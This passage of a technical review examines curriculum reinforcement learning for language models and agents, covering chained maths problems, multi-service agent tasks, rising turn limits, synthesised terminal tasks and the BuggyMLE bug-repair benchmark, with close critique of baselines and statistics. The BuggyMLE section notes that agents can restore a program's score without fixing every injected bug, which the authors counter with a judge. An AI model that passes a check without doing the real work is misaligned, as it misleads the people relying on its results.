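In the main experiment, Motwani and colleagues trained the Qwen model for 200 updates at each chain length from one to five, with 200 problems per length and 16 rollouts per problem. They tested a checkpoint every 50 updates, kept the one that did best on validation tasks, and started the next length from it. They compared the result with three runs that used the same total computation: one on single problems only, one on a random mixture of all five lengths, and one on chains of five only. The table gives percent accuracy on test chains of each length.

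| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems, 200 updates | 83.2 | 39.4 | 18.4 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Single problems, equal computation | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Mixed lengths, equal computation | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five, equal computation | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Staged, up to two | 85.9 | 56.2 | 28.6 | 12.1 | 6.3 |
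| Staged, up to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

The percentages imply that the test set had 336 chains of five problems, of which the model solved 12 before training and 33 after the full curriculum. That gain is much larger than noise would explain, but most of it came in the first two stages. The model solved 21 after training on chains of two, 29 after chains of three, 31 after chains of four and 33 after chains of five.

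Dividing each column by the one before it estimates how often the model gets one more problem right. From one problem to two, this ratio rose from 42% before training to 68% afterwards, a little over half way to the 86% that independent errors would give. From four problems to five, it was 53% before training and 52% afterwards. The 53% figure is very uncertain because it rests on only 12 successes, but there is no sign that training on chains of five taught the model anything specific to the fifth problem.

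Training also moved to longer chains far sooner than it should according to the theory, when the model still failed nearly half of the two-problem chains. Staged training can evidently work without near-mastery at each stage.

The run on mixed lengths is a poor baseline, so it doesn't show that a well-tuned mixture would lose to a curriculum. According to the theory, mixing five lengths should make learning about five times slower, because only some updates use problems of the useful length. Instead, accuracy on pairs dropped from 35.1% to 12.7%, even though the researchers kept the run's best validation checkpoint. Something else probably went wrong. For example, each update used only one problem, so switching between lengths may have made training unstable.

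*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) provides separate evidence for starting with short problems. It reports that a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on problems ordered from easy to hard, reached 98% accuracy on problems that required looking up to 256 steps ahead, without writing out its reasoning.

### Had the short problems stopped teaching?

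The two runs on single problems help separate the effect of longer chains from the effect of more training. Training beyond 200 updates raised accuracy on single problems from 83.2% to 86.8%, so the model had not finished learning from them. Accuracy on pairs did not rise and stayed within a few points of the untrained model's. The longer run ended slightly ahead of the curriculum on single problems (86.8% to 86.0%) but 21 points behind it on pairs, so more training on single problems could not replace practice on chains.

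In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested chaining on problems that did seem saturated. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 12,000 MATH problems. The share it solved in all eight attempts rose from almost zero to over 50% within 50 updates and settled around 75%. From a checkpoint partway through training, they took the 7,200 problems that the model always solved and trained on them in two ways. In one run, the model made up to 32 attempts at each problem, so that training could use any wrong answer that turned up. In the other, they used the problems to build linked pairs, and the model made eight attempts at each pair.

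| Training on solved problems | Four mathematics tests | Two broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 48.0 |
| Single problems, up to 32 attempts | 10.0 | 47.9 |
| Linked pairs, 8 attempts | 12.3 | 50.1 |

This is better evidence that longer problems can restore a signal that more attempts cannot. But each method had only one run, and three repeated runs of a larger model varied by about 1 to 1.6 percentage points on most individual tests.

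The link between the problems seems to matter more than the length of the prompt. In another comparison, Xu, Bai and colleagues trained on 12,000 examples of each kind and averaged the scores on six tests. Training on single problems gave 28.1%, linked pairs gave 30.3%, and two unlinked problems in one prompt gave only 24.8%. When the prompt supplied the answer to the first problem, the score was 28.0%, about the same as for single problems.

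In another experiment, training moved to longer chains whenever performance levelled off. The average rose from 28.1% after training on single problems to 34.4% after pairs and 36.4% after chains of three. Training on pairs from the start gave 31.4%, and starting with chains of three did no better, at 29.8% to 30.3%. However, the staged runs had more updates, and no comparison run spent those extra updates on single problems.

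### Transfer to other tests

Motwani and colleagues tested their GSM8K-trained model on harder mathematics and on largely unrelated tasks. GSM-Symbolic P2 contains longer variants of GSM8K problems, and Hash-hop requires following links between random strings in a long text.

| Test | Untrained | Single problems | Staged, up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.2 | 66.2 | 69.2 |
| GSM-Symbolic P2 | 43.1 | 47.6 | 52.0 |
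| AIME 2024 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 10.5 |
| Propositional logic | 22.9 | 12.4 | 47.1 |
| Sentence reordering | 9.6 | 9.8 | 18.8 |
| Hash-hop | 16.0 | 14.8 | 18.7 |

Scores fell slightly on geometry, from 3.7% to 2.6%, and on the Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid, from 76.2% to 74.9%.

Motwani and colleagues emphasise that the AIME 2024 score doubled. With 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems, the score rose from 49 correct attempts out of 960 to 101. This gain of 52 is smaller than the 64 that would come from learning to solve two more problems every time. The low sampling temperature of 0.1 also makes repeated attempts similar, so the 960 attempts provide much less evidence than 960 independent ones would. The logic result is more impressive, especially because single-problem training lowered that score.

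The single-problem column appears to come from the 200-update run, not the one with equal computation. If so, extra training may explain part of the difference. A second experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and chained MATH problems, also found less transfer. Training on chains of up to four problems raised the GSM-Symbolic P2 score from 61.4% to 64.9%, no more than training on single problems did (65.0%).

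Training on longer chains can also stop improving accuracy on single problems while it still improves accuracy on long chains. *R-Horizon* trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on single problems, pairs and chains of four. On chains of eight MATH problems, they scored 8.4%, 21.4% and 50.6%, respectively. On single problems from four mathematics tests, they averaged 74.3%, 76.1% and 73.7%. A developer who validated only on long chains would therefore choose the version trained on chains of four, although the version trained on pairs did best on single problems.

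Motwani and colleagues also claim that their curriculum taught the model abilities it originally lacked. On chains of six to eight problems, the model trained on the curriculum clearly outperformed the original even when each got 128 attempts. In the mathematics runs discussed earlier, by contrast, training reduced the number of problems a model could solve in many attempts. But the original model may have had the ability and rarely used it, since a model that solves a chain once in a thousand attempts has only a 12% chance of solving it within 128.

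### No guarantee that ignores length

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a low error rate on single steps cannot guarantee success on tasks of every length. Training only on single steps until they are nearly perfect would take less compute, but it does not ensure that the model can combine them in longer problems.

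Their simplest example is inserting the numbers 1 to T into a list, one at a time. Suppose a model makes every insertion correctly except the last. If single-step training covers all T insertions equally, the model's error rate is 1/T, or 1% for T = 100, but it fails every attempt at the full task because each attempt includes the last insertion. If its errors were independent and occurred at the same 1% rate, it would still complete the full task about 37% of the time.

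For less extreme cases, they define a coverage factor. Take each situation that can come up in a long task, meaning an operation together with its input. Divide the expected number of times it comes up in a rollout, assuming no mistake so far, by its share of the single-step training data. The largest of these ratios is the coverage factor C, and

$$P(\text{the long task fails}) \le C \times \text{single-step error rate}$$

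C is at least T even if the training data perfectly matches long tasks, and it grows when the match is poor. Suppose deletions from a large tree make up 1% of single-step training but come up twice in every long task, which makes C at least 200. A model with a single-step error rate of 0.5% might make all of its mistakes on those deletions, which would mean it gets half of them wrong. The bound is then 200 × 0.005 = 1, so it guarantees nothing.

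The bound is also optimistic because it assumes that a model handles a step in the middle of a long prompt as well as it handles the same step alone. The gap between single problems and pairs in Motwani and colleagues' experiment suggests that this is often false. If a task branches, the model may also have to choose between several possible next steps, which single-step training never requires. In that case, even perfect single-step accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model will complete the task.

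A guarantee in the other direction is easier to get. If a mistake on the first step always ruins a long task, a model fails first steps no more often than it fails long tasks, and this bound doesn't depend on T.

He and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to update data structures such as lists and trees, using either single operations or sequences of them. Training on single operations often improved accuracy on those operations but did little for sequences. Training on sequences improved accuracy on sequences and kept or improved it on single operations. Both runs had the same number of training updates, but each sequence contains several operations, so the model trained on sequences was also trained on more operations. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly finds that gains on separate mathematical skills do not reliably carry over to problems that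 combine them.

Difficulty also depends on how the steps fit together, not just on how many there are. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied this in Countdown, the arithmetic game described earlier. Models learned shallow, balanced solutions before deep, lopsided ones. Even at the same depth, some arrangements of calculations remained much harder than others. A curriculum that only lengthens a single chain of problems doesn't give the model practice with most of these arrangements.

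In a small test on tool use, He and colleagues trained one model on requests that needed a single function call and another on requests that needed several. Only the second model did well on both kinds. But the calls in the multi-call requests run in parallel, so the test doesn't show whether a model can carry a result from one call to the next.

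## Longer workflows and higher turn limits for agents

Most agents have to use results from earlier tool calls in later ones, and they work under a turn limit, the maximum number of turns allowed in one rollout. A developer who wants longer rollouts can either set tasks that need more steps or allow more turns on the same tasks. Researchers describe both as a longer horizon, but requiring more steps makes tasks harder, while allowing more turns makes them easier.

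Suppose 80% of an agent's turns make progress and the rest are wasted, for example on a search that finds nothing. If a wasted turn does no other harm, the agent completes a task whenever it gets enough useful turns before the limit.

| Useful turns the task needs | Success with a limit of 5 turns | Success with a limit of 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 99% |
| 9 | 0% | 38% |

Raising the turn limit on the short task makes success almost certain. A group of eight rollouts then has only a 5% chance of containing both successes and failures, so a higher limit can saturate a task without any learning. A developer who lengthens the workflow and raises the limit at the same time sees success move from 33% to 38%, and could easily conclude that little had changed. In the mathematics chains, one wrong answer made every later answer wrong, but an agent with spare turns can often recover from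 a mistake.

### Tasks that span several environments

Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossEnv*, made tasks longer by having them run across several services. In their example, an agent books a flight and a hotel, then reserves a restaurant that suits the arrival time and the hotel's location. Their program builds such tasks in six steps:

1. Draw a graph of each environment. The nodes are the kinds of things its tools handle, such as people, cities and hotels, and the arrows are what the tools can do, such as finding hotels in a city.
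2. Merge the graphs wherever they share a node. A flight service and a hotel service might share "person" and "city".
3. Sample a connected piece of the merged graph that covers at least two environments, and keep it if it makes a sensible workflow.
4. Fill in the data and remove contradictions, so that a hotel has the same address in the booking service and the map service.
5. Run a reference solution, then write the instruction and the rules that check tool results and the final state of the databases.
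6. Reset the environments, replay the reference solution, and have an agent attempt the task five times. Keep the task if the replay passes and at least two attempts succeed.

The fourth step prevents contradictions like those among RandomWorld's random values. The sixth step, like RandomWorld's GPT-4o check, removes many hard tasks along with the broken ones. A task that the agent solves 20% of the time has only a 26% chance of passing.

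The curriculum has five levels. The fifth adds questions to a simulated user, and the tests on longer workflows use only the first four.

| Level | Environments per task | Training method | Training tasks | Average calls in the reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | Supervised | 800 | 4.7 |
| 2 | Two, in one business domain | GRPO | 579 | 4.8 |
| 3 | Three or more, in one domain | GRPO | 620 | 8.7 |
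| 4 | Three or more, across domains | GRPO | 600 | 12.7 |

Level 2 tasks are hardly longer than level 1 tasks, while levels 3 and 4 require more calls as well as more environments or domains. The turn limit also rises, from 32 at level 2 to 40 at level 3. Both limits are several times the length of a typical reference solution, so the increase probably mattered little.

The reward is mostly partial credit. If no checks pass at the start, an agent that passes nine of ten without breaking any rules gets 0.765, and one that completes the task gets between 0.95 and 1. Rollouts in a group can therefore get different rewards even when none completes the task, so the longest tasks still provide some training signal.

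### Workflows longer than any in training

Yu and colleagues tested checkpoints from each level on two sets of 40 tasks. The reference solutions had 16–18 calls in one set and 24–28 in the other, compared with at most 14 in training. The 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models improved on both sets between level 1 and level 4. The 1.7-billion-parameter model got worse on longer tasks late in the curriculum.

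The score was the average share of checks passed, which can rise without the agent finishing any more tasks. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't show that agents can reliably complete long workflows. The reference length also isn't a minimum, so an agent might finish a 24-call task in fewer calls.

The smallest model's decline could be partly noise. If the share of checks passed has a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, an average over 40 tasks has a standard error of almost 5 points. But another test also suggests the smallest model learned less from the curriculum. Yu and colleagues tested all three models on pairs of familiar environments, including some pairs that had never appeared together in training. The table gives each model's improvement over its untrained version, in percentage points.

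| Model size | Full success, familiar pairs | Full success, new pairs | Tool-result checks, new pairs | Final-state checks, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | +6.7 | +5.3 | +38.9 | 0.0 |
| 4 billion | +30.0 | +24.0 | +33.7 | +26.9 |
| 8 billion | +28.0 | +16.0 | +34.3 | +14.6 |

The smallest model got much better at obtaining the right information, but on new pairs it got no better at leaving the databases in the right state. Longer workflows usually need more database changes, so this weakness could explain why further training on long tasks didn't help.

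A developer might therefore keep an earlier checkpoint for a small model than for a large one. But stopping at the first drop in final-state accuracy would be risky, because it would have ended the 8-billion-parameter model's training too early. After level 3, that model called more of the required tools than before but passed fewer final-state checks. It passed more of them after levels 4 and 5.

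It is safer to finish the curriculum, keep the checkpoint from each level, and choose among them afterwards. With only a few levels, this requires little extra evaluation. The validation set should include tasks longer than those in training, because the small model's decline might not show on shorter ones. Forty tasks are probably too few for choosing a checkpoint. The small model might also have done better with more practice at levels 2 and 3, which would be a reason to slow the curriculum rather than end it. Still, after all five levels, it scored 0.8 to 5 points higher than the untrained model on three outside benchmarks and the same, 7.7%, on a fourth, Claw-Eval, a set of general assistant tasks.

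### How much of the gain came from length?

The 8-billion-parameter model improved more on the outside benchmarks. Its score rose from 1.7 to 10.8 on DeepPlanning, a set of shopping tasks with many constraints, and from 14.4 to 23.6 on Claw-Eval. Yu and colleagues tested whether multi-environment tasks caused the gains by training two copies from the same supervised checkpoint, one on single-environment tasks and one on tasks that spanned several environments.

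| Training | τ²-Bench | DeepPlanning | Claw-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 1.7 | 14.4 |
| Supervised only | 8.5 | 3.3 | 16.9 |
| Then one environment per task | 8.8 | 6.7 | 15.4 |
| Then several environments per task | 11.5 | 7.5 | 20.0 |

Training across environments gave the better result on all three benchmarks, but its lead, calculated from the percentages, was only 20 tasks out of 690, or about 1.7 standard errors. On τ²-Bench, it only made up for the drop from supervised training. Yu and colleagues do not report matching the two sets of training tasks for length, so the comparison can't separate the effect of longer workflows from that of practice at moving between services.

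They also compared the curriculum with training on a random mixture of levels 2–4. Both runs started from the same supervised checkpoint and used about 240 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. The curriculum run had a higher success rate at every level on 180 validation tasks. It also fitted more rollouts into the same compute because it began with short tasks. This is a practical advantage, but it means the higher success rates may have come from more practice rather than from the order of the tasks. Yu and colleagues point out that the runs also differed in batch size and other settings.

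The *CrossEnv* generator could support a cleaner test. One group of agents would train on five-call tasks and another on twelve-call tasks. Both groups would have the same three environments, the same number of tasks and the same total amount of generated text. Any difference in results would then come from task length or from the difficulty that length brings.

### Extending the solution before the instruction

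*Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lengthens tasks without adding services. It starts with 639 terminal tasks based on records of real work. In each round, a language model extends a task's reference solution, a script of commands, and changes the starting files to support it. The model then updates the grader and finally rewrites the instruction. The method keeps the new task, and may extend it again in the next round, if its solution passes the grader in a fresh copy of the environment and the agent can learn every tested requirement from the instruction or the files.

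Creating the solution before the instruction helps because the model then describes work that a program has already carried out. In a small comparison over three rounds, 74.1% of candidates passed validation with this order, compared with 55.0% when the instruction came first.

One task began with a ten-line solution that compared two pairs of data files in three output formats. By round 15, the solution had grown to 347 lines, and the agent also had to repair a faulty configuration and faulty data, regenerate every comparison, write reports and pass a test suite.

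Fifteen rounds produced 37,484 tasks at about five cents each. From round 1 to round 15, the median solution grew from 67 to 374 lines and from 40 to 244 commands, while the median instruction grew only from 85 to 122 words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's chance of solving a task within four attempts fell from 90% to 2.5%.

Length alone doesn't explain this fall. In round 1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 97% of a task's checks on average. If the checks are spread evenly along the solution and every command carries the same small chance of a mistake the agent never recovers from, that score implies a chance of about 0.15% per command. At that rate, the agent would still pass about 83% of the checks with 244 commands, but in round 15 it passed 17%. Later tasks must have been harder in other ways too, perhaps because the median number of different command-line tools rose from 17 to 71. If the agent's turn or token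 budget stayed the same, longer tasks also left it fewer turns or tokens to recover from mistakes.

Li, Shi and colleagues then used PPO to train a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a random mix of tasks from all fifteen rounds. The table gives averages over three evaluations.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 41.2 | 49.4 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 22.7 | 32.0 |
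| Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, partial credit | 18.1 | 22.1 |

During training, the average rollout grew from 19–20 turns to more than 30, and the average reward rose from about 0.11 to above 0.14. The mixture of tasks did not get longer during the run, so the increase in turns came from a change in the agent's behavior. T1's rollouts lengthened similarly before its late improvement on the benchmark. Longer rollouts therefore do not show that a curriculum has made the tasks longer.

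The improvement on all three benchmarks is encouraging, but no comparison model was trained only on short tasks. The 2,820 tasks from round 1 alone might have produced much of the same gain. To find out, the developer could train one model on those tasks and another on 2,820 tasks from a middle round, stopping both after the same amount of generated text. Matching the number of rollouts instead would favour the longer tasks, because each of their rollouts would give the model more practice.

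In a supervised experiment, Li, Shi and colleagues trained the same model on six collections of terminal demonstrations, using about 36 million tokens of the agent's own output from each to keep the amount of training equal. Their own collection raised the Terminal-Bench 2 score from 41.2% to 46.8%, while the best of the other five reached 42.7%. The advantage is therefore unlikely to have come from more training text. It could still have come from the variety of the tasks, or from using Qwen models to produce its demonstrations, since a model often learns more easily from text like its own.

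### Two tasks in one episode

A developer can also lengthen tasks by joining existing ones. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a software layer that changes how an agent interacts with an environment but keeps the environment's original grader. Its Stage component changes the starting state, for instance by hiding a mug in a drawer. Its Contract component changes what the agent can see or do. Its Chain component joins two environments into one episode. For example, after putting a clean mug on a desk, the agent must also heat a potato and put it on the countertop. The agent completes the joint task only if it passes both original graders.

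With GRPO, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the modified environments solved 87.9% of ALFWorld's in-distribution test tasks, compared with 81.4% for a model trained on the original environments. On the out-of-distribution tasks, the model trained on the modified environments did slightly worse, solving 88.8% compared with 89.6%. These percentages are consistent with ALFWorld's standard test sets of 140 in-distribution and 134 out-of-distribution tasks. If those sets were used, the differences are nine tasks and one task, and the in-distribution gain is only about 1.5 standard errors.

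These results do not show that chaining helps reinforcement learning. The automatic procedure that designs the modified environments leaves out Chain because it cannot easily observe the internal state of joined environments. Huang and colleagues report no separate reinforcement-learning run on chained tasks.

The researchers tested Chain only as a source of written advice. A model attempted pairs of software-repair tasks, and they turned its rollouts into short tips for an agent whose weights stayed fixed. With tips from chained tasks, the agent solved 49.6% of single tasks in SWE-bench Verified, about the same as with tips from ordinary tasks (49.9%), but the average number of steps fell from 55.0 to 42.0.

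Practice on longer episodes produced shorter ones, probably because the two joined tasks share a step budget, so every step used on the first leaves one fewer for the second. One of the tips is to accept a "good enough" solution to the first task to save steps for the second. Chain therefore makes the episode longer while tightening the limit on each task, and a reinforcement-learning test would need to vary episode length and the per-task limit separately.

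### More turns on the same tasks

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, left the tasks alone and raised the turn limit during training. They call the method ScalingInter-RL. It uses an increasing list of limits h₁ < h₂ < … < hₙ and moves to the next after a fixed number of updates:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \delta_h$$

When the agent answered questions using a search engine, the limit was 5 turns for the first 100 updates, 8 for the next 100, and 10 after that. This schedule was fixed in advance and did not depend on the agent's success rate.

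The first experiments kept the turn limit constant. With a limit of 10, the training reward rose faster than with 5 but then collapsed, as the agent fell into repetitive and unproductive actions. With a limit of 5, training was stable but the reward levelled off. Raising the limit during training avoided the collapse and ended at a higher reward than either constant limit.

The ceiling comes from the turn limit. If a question needs six turns, every rollout fails under a limit of five, so the question provides GRPO with no training signal until the limit is raised.

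The cause of the collapse is less certain. Xi, Huang and colleagues mention noisy updates and the difficulty of telling which actions led to the reward. GRPO in its usual form gives every action in a rollout the same advantage. If an agent repeats a useless search four times and then finds the answer, the update makes the useless searches more likely too. A limit of five turns would often have cut off such a rollout before it succeeded. This mechanism fits the repetitive behaviour, but no experiment isolates it.

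The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning with ScalingInter-RL for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The category scores imply the number of tasks in each test.

| Test | Tasks | Ordinary training | Rising turn limit | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (using websites) | 50 | 22.0% | 26.0% | 2 |
| Search questions | 400 | 34.0% | 38.3% | 17 |
| TextCraft | 100 | 89.0% | 91.0% | 2 |
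| BabyAI | 90 | 92.2% | 96.7% | 4 |

The paper's text gives 16% for ordinary training on WebArena, but the category scores add up to 22%. The rising turn limit gave the better result every time, with a total gain of 25 tasks out of 640. If errors are independent, that is about 1.6 standard errors, so the improvement is probable but not certain. Xi, Huang and colleagues stress that their agent solved some of TextCraft's deepest tasks while the ordinary agent solved none, but their agent solved only one of the three tasks in that category.

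A later version of *AgentGym-RL*, submitted to a conference, tests other schedules on the search questions.

| Turn limits | Updates between changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 8, 10 | 75 | 37.8 |
| 5, 8, 10 | 100 | 38.3 |
| 5, 8, 10 | 125 | 38.5 |
| 3, 8, 13 | 100 | 36.8 |
| 8, 10, 12 | 100 | 37.6 |
| 5, 10, 15 | 100 | 39.1 |
| 5, 7, 9 | 100 | 37.8 |

The scores differ by at most nine questions out of 400, so they give no reason to prefer one schedule. All seven schedules beat the 34.0% from ordinary training, which makes it less likely that the original gain was luck. But ordinary training was run only once, and if that run scored low by chance, every schedule would look good by comparison.

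The schedule that began with a limit of 8 turns did about as well as those that began with 5, even though training with a constant limit of 10 collapsed. This casts some doubt on the claim that the agent must start with short rollouts. Perhaps training collapses only when the starting limit is above some threshold between 8 and 10, or perhaps the collapse was partly chance and another run with a limit of 10 would have avoided it. Repeating the constant-limit runs with several random seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

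### What the turn-limit experiment controls

ScalingInter-RL isolates the effect of length better than the other designs because the questions, tools and grader stay the same. The remaining difference is computation. If every rollout used all its turns, a 300-update run with limits of 5, 8 and 10 would use 23% fewer turns than one with a constant limit of 10. The savings in computation could be larger, since the model processes a longer history in later turns. Extra turns therefore don't explain why the method beat the ten-turn run, though it did use more turns than the five-turn run.

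A fair comparison should also use the ten-turn run's best checkpoint, because that run led early and then collapsed, and a developer would not keep its final checkpoint. In the reward curves, the run with the rising turn limit eventually reached a higher reward, but testing the ten-turn run's best checkpoint from before the collapse would show how much of the rising limit's benefit remains.

The five-turn run illustrates a plateau that harder tasks would not fix, since its agent might have solved more questions with more turns. To check, a developer can count the failed rollouts that reached the turn limit and read some of them. A higher limit may help if the agent was still making progress, but it may only reinforce repetition if the agent was repeating itself.

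Changing the turn limit during training makes the training reward an unreliable measure of progress, as RLVE's rising difficulty does. To compare checkpoints from different stages, the developer should test them all with the same limit, preferably the one the agent will have when deployed. The developer should also restart the patience window whenever the training limit rises, because a plateau with a five-turn limit is weak evidence of what the agent can learn with ten.

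## BuggyMLE and its three training curricula

In their November 2026 paper on BuggyMLE, Wu and colleagues, from Google Research, Google DeepMind and two American universities, make tasks harder in stages and also keep the checkpoint with the best validation score. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to repair machine-learning code in three separate runs: one on easy tasks only, one on hard tasks only, and one that moved from easy to hard. Held-out scores eventually fell in all three. The easy-to-hard run produced the best agent, and the only one that clearly improved on programming tasks outside the training environment.

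### Breaking a repository and grading the repair

Each task starts from a working repository, a collection of code files that trains a model on some dataset and reports a score. Language-model agents then break it and repair it:

1. An injector agent explores the repository and adds mistakes wherever they fit, from data loading to the final output. A budget sets how many files, lines and hunks it must change. A hunk is an unbroken block of changed lines.
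2. A script runs the damaged program. The task survives only if the program crashes or its score falls by more than three standard deviations of the normal variation between runs. If an attempt fails, the injector gets feedback and tries again, up to five times.
3. An oracle agent undoes the changes, starting with the likeliest culprits, until the original score returns. It then applies each change alone to the original code, which separates real bugs from harmless edits.
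4. A solver agent receives the damaged repository and the original score, but not the original code. It can run any command and edit any file until it declares the repair finished or reaches a limit.

Some bugs are hard to notice. In one task, the injector added random noise to the predictions in the file that writes the final answers, but this did not change the validation score. The untrained Qwen model saw a gap of 0.005 between its validation score and the expected score, and spent 43 turns adjusting text-processing settings without opening that file. The agent trained on all difficulties had removed the noise by turn 6.

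A repair counts as complete only if the score returns to at least 99% of the original, the program still runs the modules that contained the bugs, and a language-model judge finds that the agent properly fixed every verified bug. The judge is necessary because an agent can restore the score without fixing every bug. On benchmark tasks with ten bugs, Claude Opus 5.5 restored the score in 14 of 22 but completed the repair in only three.

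The budget makes tasks harder without changing the repository or the dataset. It works like RLVE's difficulty levels, except that Wu and colleagues set it by hand. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) instead links difficulty to the model's own ability. One model both injects and repairs bugs, and its failed repairs become new, more complicated bugs.

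### An index fitted to eight benchmarks

Wu and colleagues also propose the Code Complexity Index (CCI), which estimates how hard a coding benchmark is from its code alone. It uses ten measurements in three groups: the size of the repository, the dependencies between its files, and the size of the required fix. They put the measurements on a common logarithmic scale and average them within each group. A regression on published solve rates then supplies the weights:

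$$\text{raw CCI} = 0.99\,z_{\text{fix}} + 0.34\,z_{\text{dependencies}} - 0.64\,z_{\text{size}}$$

The final index runs from 0 for SWE-bench Verified, where models solve 71% of tasks on average, to 1 for ProgramBench, where they solve none. It explains 95.1% of the variance in average solve rates across eight benchmarks.

That fit is weaker evidence than its R² of 0.951 suggests, because the regression chose three weights and an intercept to match only eight averages. In an ordinary regression of that size, even random measurements would give an R² of 3/7, or 0.43, on average. Adjusting for the number of weights lowers the R² to about 0.91. When the researchers left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its average from the other seven, the typical error was only 4.8 percentage points. But they also compared nine versions of the regression on the same eight benchmarks, so the index still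 needs a test on new ones. The minus sign is also a reason for caution, because it makes a larger repository count as easier when the other two measures stay the same, which may not hold elsewhere.

The training runs do not depend on the index, because their difficulty bands are ranges of hunk counts. More direct evidence supports using hunks to set difficulty. When the researchers damaged 200 repositories with budgets of 1, 10 and 30 hunks, the fitted solve rate fell as the budget rose for all six commercial models they tested.

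### Three runs on the same forty repositories

Each run began with supervised training on successful repairs, most of them made by stronger models, and continued with GRPO. The reinforcement-learning tasks came from 40 repositories. The injector inserted bugs into them separately for each difficulty band. Every update used ten tasks with eight rollouts each, so four updates covered all the tasks once. The table covers each run up to the checkpoint the researchers kept.

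| Run | Hunks per task | Updates | Passes over the tasks | Turn limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy Only | 1–5 | 150 | 37.5 | 40 | Score and bugs fixed |
| All Difficulties, Easy stage | 1–5 | 144 | 36 | 40 | Mainly score |
| All Difficulties, Medium stage | 10–12 | 100 | 25 | 40 | Score and bugs fixed |
| All Difficulties, Hard stage | 30–34 | 72 | 18 | 80, then 60 | Score and bugs fixed |
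| Hard Only | 30–34 | 400 | 100 | 60 | Score and bugs fixed |

The runs also differed in their supervised training. All Difficulties used 3,135 example repairs across all bands, while Easy Only used 936 easy ones and Hard Only used 628 hard ones.

Most stages gave equal weight to the score and the individual bugs:

$$R = 0.5\,p + 0.5\,j$$

Here p is the share of the lost score that the agent recovered, and j is the share of bugs that a judge considered fixed, with half credit for partial fixes. In the Easy stage of All Difficulties, the reward was instead 0.8p + 0.2 once the score was back to 99% of the original. Below that level, the agent was rewarded for improving the score, making the code resemble the original, and editing the right places.

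Suppose ten bugs lower a program's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.40, and four of them cause nearly all of the drop. An agent that fixes those four raises accuracy to 0.792, so p is 0.98. The score-based reward is then 0.984, and fixing the other six bugs could add only 0.016. Under the other formula, the reward is 0.69, and fixing the other six could add 0.31. The score-based reward is adequate for the Easy stage because most of those tasks have a single hunk.

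Partial credit is especially important on the hard tasks. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a 30-billion-parameter model four attempts at each of 63 tasks with injected bugs and graded every repair as pass or fail. The model failed all four attempts at 47 tasks, and passed some attempts and failed others at only 13. A pass-or-fail reward for repairing 30 hunks would probably leave a 9-billion-parameter model with even less to learn from. Demonstrations can help, since brief supervised training on a stronger model's repairs enabled the model to pass some, but not all, of its attempts at three of five tasks it had always failed before.

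Partial credit has a drawback late in training, when a task's rollouts become alike. GRPO can then treat a tiny difference in reward like a large one, as with RLVE's sorting tasks, even though a difference of 0.02 could easily be random variation in the program's score. Such noise would matter most in Easy Only, where the agent practised 40 mostly single-hunk tasks nearly 38 times each.

### Choosing a checkpoint within one difficulty band

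For each run, Wu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest held-out score in the run's target band, which was 1–5 hunks for Easy Only and 30–34 hunks for the other two curricula. The validation sets had 31 easy, 32 medium and 29 hard tasks.

These tasks contained new bugs, but in repositories from the training set. By the selected checkpoint, the All Difficulties agent had made 632 attempts to repair each training repository. It could have learned what the undamaged code usually looks like, which would help on the validation tasks but not in an unfamiliar repository. The researchers had set aside 37 other repositories that they could have used for a harder validation set.

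The validation sets are also small. If scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.35, the average over 29 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026), a study of 60 supervised runs on mathematics, choosing checkpoints with about 310 validation examples instead of 32 raised test accuracy by 0.32 percentage points. Even with the larger set, the chosen checkpoint was only 0.01 points better than the last one (95% interval −0.33 to +0.35). These results imply that choosing with 32 examples was about 0.3 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint. Selection helps more when performance drops sharply late in a run, as it did in Hard Only.

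Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, propose ranking checkpoints without a validation set, using recent training reward on the problems where the model was least certain of its answers. With models of up to a billion parameters trained on grade-school mathematics, the results were broadly similar to those of ordinary validation. Those runs made only about one pass over the problems, whereas the agent in BuggyMLE had attempted each task many times, so a high reward on the hardest training tasks could reflect memorization.

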